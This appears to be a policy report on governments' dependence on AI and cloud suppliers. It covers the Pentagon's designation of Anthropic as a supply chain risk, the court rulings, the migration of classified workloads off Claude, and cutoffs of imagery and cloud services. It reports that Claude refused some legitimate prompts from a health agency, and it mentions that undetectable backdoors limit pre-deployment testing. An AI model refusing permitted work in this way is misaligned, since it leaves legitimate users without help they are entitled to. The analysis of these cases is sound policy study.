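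Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave partly technical reasons. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous attacks, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" when they met on February 24, but he would not give a supplier a veto over his department.

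The Pentagon also worried that it might have to ask permission in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the appeal, connects the question to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael did not point to anything the company had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to that use.

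At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. The California court later remarked that it is hard to believe one supplier is both a risk and essential. Still, the second threat is good evidence of how much the Pentagon needed the model.

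Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination is dated March 3. Anthropic (2026), in its brief to the appeals court, notes that it received a notice on March 4 but did not see one of the determinations until March 19. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days.

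Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary, reports that they told the California court contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Under that designation, a contractor could also use Claude as a tool for writing military software. By then, many companies had acted on the broader ban. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

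### Days for civilian agencies, months for the military

Some civilian agencies lost access to Claude on the day of the president's order. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, the platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access for its staff. The Department of Veterans Affairs followed on March 3. By the end of that week, the Treasury had removed the models and Homeland Security was blocking them with firewalls. On March 2, three days after the order, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it, which an agency should ideally know before a cutoff.

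Meanwhile, Claude kept running in the military's classified systems, so the ban removed it most slowly from where the government said it was most dangerous. This was partly because the president's order included a grace period, and partly because the military had built Claude into software that people used for their daily work. A civilian administrator could block a website or a shared service in minutes.

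The removal period overlapped with the war against Iran. CSIS found Claude still in Maven after the removal order, so the military's main targeting platform depended during this period on a model that the Pentagon had formally declared a risk. The Pentagon evidently thought that losing Claude at once would be worse than keeping it for a while. Removing a tool in wartime has its own dangers, so the delay doesn't prove that the declaration was insincere. Claude's presence in Maven is also not evidence that it played a part in any particular strike.

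Courts also affected the timing. On March 26 the California court suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two formal designations. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion piece, says the administration then reportedly let employees and contractors keep using Claude. Some civilian agencies may therefore have gone without it for only a month. The Pentagon remained free to change suppliers, and its other designation stayed in force after the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial management of military technology "during an active military conflict".

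The best evidence about the pace of the migration comes from Michael. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports what he told journalists on September 10. About 90 percent of the work had moved, he said, Maven had moved "months ago", and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Counting from the removal order gives these times:

| Milestone | Date | Days after the order |
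|---|---|---|
| Removal order | March 5 | 0 |
| Maven moved, if "months ago" means at least two | By about July 10 | At most 127 |
| Deadline for removal | September 1 | 180 |
| About 90 percent moved | September 10 | 189 |
| Michael's forecast for the rest | September 30 | 209 |

Replacing Claude therefore took at most about four months for Maven and a little over six months for 90 percent of the classified work, and would take about seven months for all of that work if the forecast held. The last 10 percent missed the deadline. These figures are rough, and they come from an official who had reason to present the migration as a success and did not say what the 90 percent was a percentage of. Still, they are consistent with DoorDash's guess that replacing one embedded Chinese model might take it six months.

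A user who loses a model without warning would probably do worse than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon had a large budget, several American companies eager to take over, and a supplier that had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. Most importantly, the old model kept working while staff tested the new ones. Before a new version of Claude could enter operational use, the cloud companies and the Pentagon each tested it, partly by comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. A different company's model would presumably need at least as much checking. However, the military might have moved faster if the old model had stopped working.

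The invented crisis desk is closer to the civilian agencies' position. If the supplier of its hosted model closed the account one evening, the desk would have to rely on its fallback model immediately, without a six-month transition. It would need to know in advance how many months of real work the fallback could handle, and which tasks would require staff to go back to reading the reports themselves.

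### What Anthropic could still do

In a March 2 memo that became the main justification for the ban, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also described a "black box controlled by a hostile party". His warning combined several powers that differ greatly in how fast they work and who holds them.

| Lever | Who holds it | Evidence from the case |
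|---|---|---|
| Shutting down or altering a delivered copy | Not Anthropic, for the military's copies | The government did not dispute that Anthropic lacked access |
| Training refusals into the model | Anthropic, before delivery | Claude refused some requests from a health agency in 2025 |
| Limiting use by contract | Anthropic and its partners | Two limits, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce |
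| Withholding later versions | Anthropic | Anthropic offered to help with a transition |
| Banning the supplier | The government | This removed Claude from most systems |

There is strong evidence that Anthropic could not shut Claude down remotely. Anthropic's part in a military deployment ended when it delivered the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, the California court found, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the copy, and it could not read what users typed. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block an answer. Michael had also warned of "drift", meaning Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. But a delivered copy does not learn from new data, and Anthropic can replace it only by training and delivering another model. The government offered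 no evidence of a back door and eventually stopped relying on the idea.

This finding applies only to Anthropic and the military's copies. The companies that run the servers might be able to stop a copy even though Anthropic cannot. The finding also does not apply to a customer with an ordinary hosted model, such as the crisis desk, because the supplier can close the customer's account.

Refusals give Anthropic leverage over Claude's users, and the company builds them in openly. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. The government repeatedly cited the example of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Claude may have refused because legitimate questions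 about dangerous diseases can resemble questions from someone planning an attack.

The CDC case is weak evidence about the military's copies, though, because the agency was using the commercial version, which has additional safeguards that can intervene during use. Claude Gov had no such safeguards. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC considered the refusals malicious. The refusals do show that a supplier's general safety choices can hinder a legitimate user the supplier hadn't considered. This is usually a nuisance, but it could be serious during an epidemic.

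A user can discover most such refusals in advance by giving the model realistic tasks and seeing which it declines. The Pentagon tested each version before use, and the California court observed that the government never explained why this would not be enough. But the government also argued in court that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", and research on undetectable backdoors supports the view that testing cannot rule this out. The same is true of every other developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

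The contract gave Anthropic no technical control, and the company would not have known if an officer had used Claude for surveillance of Americans. A contract can still affect what people do, because government lawyers and partner companies generally try to comply with its terms. An officer who is unsure whether a term covers an urgent operation may hesitate or have to wait for a lawyer. This part of Michael's complaint is reasonable even if Anthropic was right about both limits.

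Over time, the supplier's strongest leverage probably comes from new versions. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch". Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's reply that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The developer cannot interfere with a frozen copy, but CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models suggest that such a copy falls well behind newer models within months. To keep up, the user has to accept new versions, and the developer can train different behavior into each one. Testing each version before installing it reduces this risk, but the user has to run the older model in the meantime.

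As far as the government's evidence shows, none of these powers interrupted a military operation. Users lost access to Claude because their own government decided to remove it. An assessment limited to hostile suppliers would have missed this cutoff, and a civilian office that had never worried about Anthropic's loyalty still needed a substitute within a day.

### "An adversary" or "any person"

Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Both laws define the term as the possibility that someone will interfere with technology the government uses, but differences in their wording affected the outcome.

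| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology in federal agencies more generally |
| Notice to the supplier | The law requires none in advance | Required in advance unless national security makes the case urgent |
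| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

Congress passed the provision that became section 3252 out of concern that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack. The Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found the decision arbitrary, noting that Michael's four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale and that he had written it after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for criticizing the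 government.

Lin based that last conclusion on the sequence of events. The two limits had been in force for two years without a security complaint. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the disagreement, and the ban came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about a revised contract, "I think we are very close here."

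The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The dispute about the operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

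The majority read the law's key words broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skillfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model's design to deny its use. The definition requires no bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

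The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that the company was excluded for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority considered the lack of advance notice harmless because Anthropic was able to respond later, before Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider the decision. It also accepted that a "clean break" was reasonable when the alternative was to examine every contractor's use of Claude separately. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that balancing such risks is a task for the president and the secretary.

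Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition. She noted that "manipulate" ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded from this and the law's history that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She argued that the majority's reading makes any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon dislikes a certain danger, not just a possible one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says in its case summary that she argued Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this must be a mistake, because the passages CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote from her opinion show the opposite.

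Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law although it had written "an adversary" in the earlier one, which supports the majority's view that a loyal American company can qualify. But "any person" only establishes who may pose a risk, not what counts as posing one. Henderson's reading still requires deception, and it gives effect to the broader phrase because a loyal company's employee could, for instance, commit sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a narrower set of threats.

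The two statutes explain only part of the disagreement between the courts. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but on free speech the courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events. Lin's conclusion also rested on the government's statement to her that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed. Signing the clause would therefore not have removed the risk, which makes it difficult to argue that refusing to sign created it. The government could answer that the refusal was evidence of how Anthropic would use a power it already had, and its lawyer said something similar to the appeals court in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

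The majority's definition is close to the idea of a leverage point, which also does not depend on motive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues in the government's favor that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on a technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This describes dependence correctly, but it has a serious weakness as a test for excluding a company, because it does not separate one AI supplier from another. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. Axios points out that Katsas's concern at the May hearing that Claude was unpredictable also applies to AI models in general. If nearly every supplier meets the definition, the secretary chooses which ones the government excludes.

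Anthropic made much the same point on October 13, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* adds that the company warned that others could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. By November 20, the court had not ruled on the request, and the exclusion under section 4713 remained in effect. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

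### Several suppliers instead of one

Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He said even a cooperative supplier might fall behind, leaving the whole military with an inferior model. The Pentagon now uses several models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. He said Maven users like the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find Grok faster than either.

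Having several suppliers protects the military against the loss of one only if another model can quickly take over the same work. Staff have to connect the second model to the classified network, test it on the actual tasks and adapt the instructions before the first one fails. If each model has its own specialty, as Michael's remark about their "different attributes" suggests, the Pentagon could still depend on a single supplier for each kind of task. It could test how replaceable a model is by switching it off during an exercise and measuring how long the work takes to recover.

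Changing the model also leaves other dependencies in place. Maven still runs on Palantir's software, and moving from Claude to ChatGPT doesn't make Palantir any easier to leave.

The ruling could make it harder for the Pentagon to keep several suppliers. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. This gives the Pentagon more bargaining power in the short run. But some companies may decide that a military contract is not worth the risk to the rest of their business, particularly after Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and the Pentagon would then depend more on the remaining bidders.

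Meanwhile, parts of the government have continued to seek out Anthropic. In April 2026 the company began offering Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, to selected organizations, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* (Novak, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, probably against China and Iran. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, at least partly to adapt the models to its needs. Novak takes this as a sign that the government needs the company more than it admits.

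The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so his argument has some force, though one specialized use does not show that the wider migration failed. The complaints of one unnamed official do not show that either. The official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, but blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. Those restrictions would hold back any company's model. Mythos is the harder problem for a policy of having several suppliers. When one company is ahead in a capability an agency badly wants, the agency must choose between a weaker substitute and the supplier it was trying to leave, and in June the NSA was still using Anthropic's model.

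## Imagery and cloud services cut off across borders

The Pentagon decided when to stop using Claude and kept it running while staff tested other models. A customer in another country often can't do either. In 2025 Ukraine lost access to satellite images that the United States had paid for, and Microsoft stopped serving an Indian refiner and withdrew cloud and AI services from an Israeli intelligence unit. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) also lost access to his Microsoft email account, in circumstances that are still disputed.

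| | Ukraine | Nayara Energy | Israel's Unit 8200 | ICC prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | US government | Microsoft | Microsoft | Disputed |
| Apparent ground | The images came through a US program | EU sanctions | Microsoft's terms of service | US sanctions |
| What stopped | Satellite images | Email, Teams and stored data | Some cloud storage and AI services | One mailbox |
| How long | About five days | At least two days | No known restoration | No known restoration |
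| Substitute | Other countries' satellites, in part | An Indian email provider | Reportedly Amazon's cloud | A Swiss email provider |

### Satellite images for Ukraine

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency buys commercial satellite images and shares them with allies through a portal called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery. In early March 2025, Ukrainian accounts on the portal stopped working. The agency confirmed on March 7 that it had "temporarily suspended" them, according to AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025). A few days earlier, the United States had halted military aid and intelligence to push Ukraine toward a peace deal. The agency's only explanation was that the decision reflected "the Administration's directive on support to Ukraine", as quoted in *Russia attacks Ukraine's energy supplies*, an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets.

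Maxar, which supplied many of the pictures, said that the US government had made the decision and that each customer decides how to share what it buys, Arab News reports. The company added that nothing had changed for its other customers. The United States was the customer and shared the images with Ukraine, so Ukraine had no contract for them that it could enforce against Maxar.

Ukrainian users apparently had no warning. According to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data*, they received a notice that attributed the cutoff to "an administrative request" and told them to reset their passwords to regain access. An analyst could have wasted the first hours trying to reset a password before learning that the US government had blocked access.

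Access returned on March 12, the day after American and Ukrainian negotiators met, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*. Of the four cases, this one most clearly shows a supply being used as a bargaining tool. Ukraine still had some images from other sources. A Ukrainian charity had bought access to a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE in 2022, and France said it would keep sharing intelligence. But radar images look very different from photographs, so software trained to find vehicles in one kind cannot simply be used on the other.

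The suspension cut off access to images, and nothing suggests that it cut off any AI tool. But images and AI tools are getting harder to separate. In June 2025 the same American agency hired Maxar to supply automatic detections of aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars, according to Maxar's *Press releases*. If a customer buys only a count of the tanks at a depot, without the images, its own staff cannot count them by eye when the service stops.

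### Images of the war with Iran

A year later, American companies restricted images of a whole region for nearly all their customers. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Planet Labs, a California company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, delayed its pictures of the Middle East by 96 hours and then by 14 days, The American Bazaar (2026) reports. On April 4 it told customers it would withhold them indefinitely, going back to March 9, with case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or in the public interest.

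Planet said in an email quoted by The Free Press Journal that it was responding to a government request for all satellite companies to withhold images "voluntarily". Vantor, as Maxar's imagery business is now called, said the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own wartime limits on who could order new pictures or buy old ones (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Both accounts may be right if officials approached some companies and relied on the existing policies of others, but customers faced restrictions either way.

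Companies have strong reasons to agree to such requests. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to study conflicts, points out in the New York Times video *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) that the American government is their biggest customer. The government also licenses American imaging satellites and can order their operators to limit what they collect or sell, a power known as shutter control. A company that expects such an order has little to gain by refusing a request.

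The two sides also disagree about the purpose of the limits. Officials fear that Iran uses commercial images to aim at American bases. Ballinger believes the limits hide the aftermath of American strikes on schools and homes. The limits could both protect troops and prevent scrutiny, since the same photograph can help an enemy aim and show the public what was hit. A short delay would be enough to hide a moving ship, but it would do less to protect a base, since an enemy can use even an old picture to see which buildings its missiles missed. That gives the military a reason to want longer limits, but it doesn't explain why they should cover damage to an Iranian school.

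SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery by July 5, three months after the indefinite ban began. Two days later the United States resumed its attacks. At the start of December the Israeli news site NEWSru (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that companies were still, or once again, limiting images of the region at the US government's request. By then the US House intelligence committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, objected that China could easily sell pictures of the same places.

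The best evidence about what replaced the missing pictures comes from journalism. In May the Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged buildings and pieces of equipment across 15 American military sites. Kelevitch (2026) recounts in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the reporters worked from 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media. They checked 109 of these against pictures from Sentinel-2, a European public satellite, but its pictures are too coarse to show much detail. The other 19 were not checked this way.

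This resembles the data voids in which chatbots found Pravda articles. When a trusted supplier withdraws, the remaining images may come from a party to the war, which chooses what to publish and could alter it. Skilled reporters with weeks to work could test the Iranian images, but software that retrieves pictures automatically would need a rule for unfamiliar sources. An officer at the invented crisis desk would need to see on the screen that the usual supplier had withdrawn.

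American diplomats also asked the European Union on May 26 to delay releasing satellite images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The images come from the Sentinel satellites of Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation program, which makes them public for free. The EU agreed on July 13, in the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). Its stated reason was that states or armed groups could use the images to threaten the EU's interests or its allies. The coordinates in the decision enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometers of open sea, so the aim was presumably to conceal ships.

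The EU took seven weeks to decide because a committee of ambassadors had to give its opinion before the member states could act. The procedure produced a public text with a reason, an exact area and a fixed delay. Planet's customers never received such a text. On July 29 the Council of the EU declared the decision's publication void in a one-sentence notice, *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), without stating whether the delay itself had ended.

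Geoawesome, a mapping website, says that an image of an unfolding event delivered a day late shows only yesterday's situation. A delayed image can be more dangerous than a missing one. If the desk's software shows the latest available image of the airport road without its date, the officer may mistake yesterday's image for a current one and assume the road is still open.

### Three Microsoft customers

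On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs India's second-largest single-site refinery, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of the company. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's Outlook email and Teams. Nayara complained that it had also lost access to its own data and to Microsoft tools, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025).

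The cutoff lasted at least two days. Rediff (2025), an Indian internet company that also publishes news, reports that it ran from Monday, July 28, to 10 a.m. on Wednesday. But the Delhi High Court took up Nayara's petition that same Monday, so the suspension may have begun earlier. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Rediff also supplied the substitute email. The refinery cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to full storage tanks and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Losing email seriously inconvenienced Nayara but did not stop it refining oil.

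Nayara called the suspension "corporate overreach" and argued that EU sanctions bind neither the United States nor India. That is true of Nayara's own duties, but Microsoft may have had to comply, because EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to any business done even partly there, and Microsoft has large European subsidiaries. But Microsoft restored the service within two weeks of the listing, while Nayara was still under sanctions. Either the sanctions had never required the suspension, or Microsoft found a lawful way to continue. Microsoft did not answer press inquiries at the time, according to WorldECR (2025), so its reasoning is unknown.

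Nayara had asked the court for an emergency order, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract, and Microsoft restored the accounts before the hearing. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favor. By Nayara's own account, however, the judge recorded only that the immediate complaint was resolved and that the company could return if the trouble recurred. The petition probably hastened the restoration, but it produced no ruling that another customer could rely on.

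As far as is known, the case involved no AI, but it matters for the crisis desk because a hosted model depends on the same kind of account. A supplier's lawyers can close such an account within days of a sanctions announcement because of a shareholder rather than anything the customer did.

In the Israeli case Microsoft enforced its own rules. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. According to Amnesty International, the system held millions of civilians' calls and could replay and analyze them. On August 15 Microsoft (2025) announced a review by an outside law firm and noted that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 the company's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft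 review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to the unit. Smith also wrote that Microsoft was a company, not a government, and that it decides what to offer its customers.

Microsoft withdrew AI services as well as storage, which makes this the most relevant of the four cases to decision support. It did not specify which AI services it withdrew, what the unit used them for, or whether they included the OpenAI language models it sells through Azure. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a foreign government losing access to a frontier model, but the public facts do not establish that this happened.

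The unit had seven weeks between the first article and the cutoff. According to Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the recordings were in a data center in the Netherlands, and the unit seems to have moved them out of the country within days of the article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The Israeli military did not comment. Recordings are fairly easy to move because a file works the same way on any company's servers. If the unit had built software around one supplier's models, as the Pentagon had with Claude, replacing that software would have taken longer.

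Microsoft said its reviewers had relied on the company's own business records and had not read the unit's stored data. A cloud company can therefore learn a good deal about a military customer from invoices and messages alone. Anthropic knew much less about the U.S. military's use of Claude Gov. Microsoft continued to supply other products to the Israeli defense ministry, including for security purposes, so its withdrawal was far narrower than the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic.

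On February 6, 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a few months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his email and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

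Microsoft disputes this, but its reported explanations differ. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, which cites the magazine DataNews, Microsoft said the court had moved Khan's mail to Proton. In June the company's president said that its actions had in no way included ending services to the ICC, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. That month, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account and had said it did so in consultation with the court. Microsoft later asked a committee of the British Parliament to correct its evidence on the subject. In Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company maintains that the court decides which users have access.

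These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft mostly denies cutting off the court, while the Associated Press reported that it had cut off one person. Plausibly, Microsoft told the court it could not lawfully serve Khan, and the two then agreed to disconnect him so that everyone else could keep working. Outsiders cannot confirm this without their correspondence. If this is what happened, it is more useful to ask whether the court had any real choice than who switched off the mailbox.

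The sanctions affected one email account and no AI system. But a decision-support system also has named users, so a similar order against a foreign minister might require an American supplier to block the person the desk's summaries are written for.

### Sanctions, export law and lists of countries

A contract gives a customer little protection in such cases. When the president sanctions someone under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, American companies must generally stop dealing with that person. The Treasury can fine a company even if it broke the rules unknowingly, and deliberate violations are crimes. A company will nearly always risk a customer's claim for damages rather than prosecution. It may not face a claim, because cloud contracts commonly let the supplier suspend service to comply with the law. EU sanctions go further and prevent a listed company from winning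 damages over a contract that the sanctions disrupted. That may be one reason it made sense for Nayara to sue in Delhi.

A company's ownership can expose it to sanctions as much as its conduct can. US sanctions automatically extend to any company in which sanctioned persons together own at least half. Rosneft's 49.13 percent stake in Nayara would fall just short of that threshold on its own. The EU avoided this problem by sanctioning Nayara by name.

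Export law restricts goods, software and technical knowledge according to where they are going and who will use them. For example, a company needs a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China, regardless of what it has promised the buyer. Governments can change these rules quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published limits on chip exports to most of the world, including EU members such as Poland, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May before companies had to comply.

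AI companies also set their own rules on access. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China or Russia. At first these limits were mostly a matter of terms and conditions, but in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from unlisted countries, after giving developers about two weeks' notice. Some Chinese customers could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sells them under separate terms.

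In September 2025, Anthropic extended its location rule to cover ownership. It now refuses any organization more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries, wherever the organization operates. This excludes a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, even though Singapore is a supported country. Anthropic argued that such firms may have to share data with their governments or help their intelligence services, and that they could use its models to train rival ones. The House committees make nearly the same argument against buying Chinese models.

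A published list is better for customers than no warning, because they can read it before they build anything. The ownership rule is harder to plan around. The contractor that maintains the crisis desk's software may be sold, and it could lose its access to Claude under a new owner. The ministry that runs the desk would have to watch for takeovers among its suppliers and their suppliers.

These rules are also imperfect. American agencies have accused Chinese developers of reaching the same models through proxy networks, which disguise where a request comes from. A foreign ministry could hardly rely on proxies in a crisis, so the rules probably constrain law-abiding customers more than determined adversaries.

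### The case for domestic capacity

Techzine reports that Khan's loss of his mailbox fueled European fears of a "kill switch" that would let Trump cut off digital services through American companies. American companies supply most of Europe's cloud computing and many of its best AI models, and an American president can forbid them to serve someone in Europe for reasons that European governments reject. The ICC, for example, sits in The Hague, and every EU country belonged to it when the sanctions took effect. People worried about a kill switch therefore argue that Europe needs data centers, cloud companies and models subject to European law. This goal is usually called digital sovereignty, or sovereign AI when it concerns models and the computers that run them.

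American companies have responded with promises. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would keep copies of its code in Switzerland, where European partners could use them if it lost. A lawsuit could delay an order, and the stored code would give the partners a starting point. But Microsoft would have to obey an order that the courts upheld, or one that stayed in force while they considered it. The promise covers the suspension of cloud operations, so it is unclear whether it would help a single sanctioned official such as Khan.

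Promises protect even less against outsiders seeing the data. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. He added that this had not happened. Keeping the data centers in Europe does not remove the risk as long as an American company controls them.

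The second reply is that alternatives are expensive. EuroStack, a February 2025 proposal for European alternatives at every level from chips to software, estimated the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. Customers might also have to accept weaker products in the meantime. Office software is comparatively easy to replace. In late 2025, news reports said the ICC was planning to switch from Microsoft's programs to openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. A capable language model and the computers to run it cost much more than word-processing software.

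The hardest objection to answer is that European data centers rely on foreign chips. Mistral, the leading French AI developer, announced in 2025 that it would build its own computing service on 18,000 processors from the American company Nvidia, whose most advanced chips are made mainly in Taiwan. The US export limits of January 2025 never took effect, but they showed that Washington was willing to ration such chips even to some of its allies. On this view, a government that pays for domestic data centers only replaces its dependence on foreign cloud providers with a less noticeable dependence on foreign chips.

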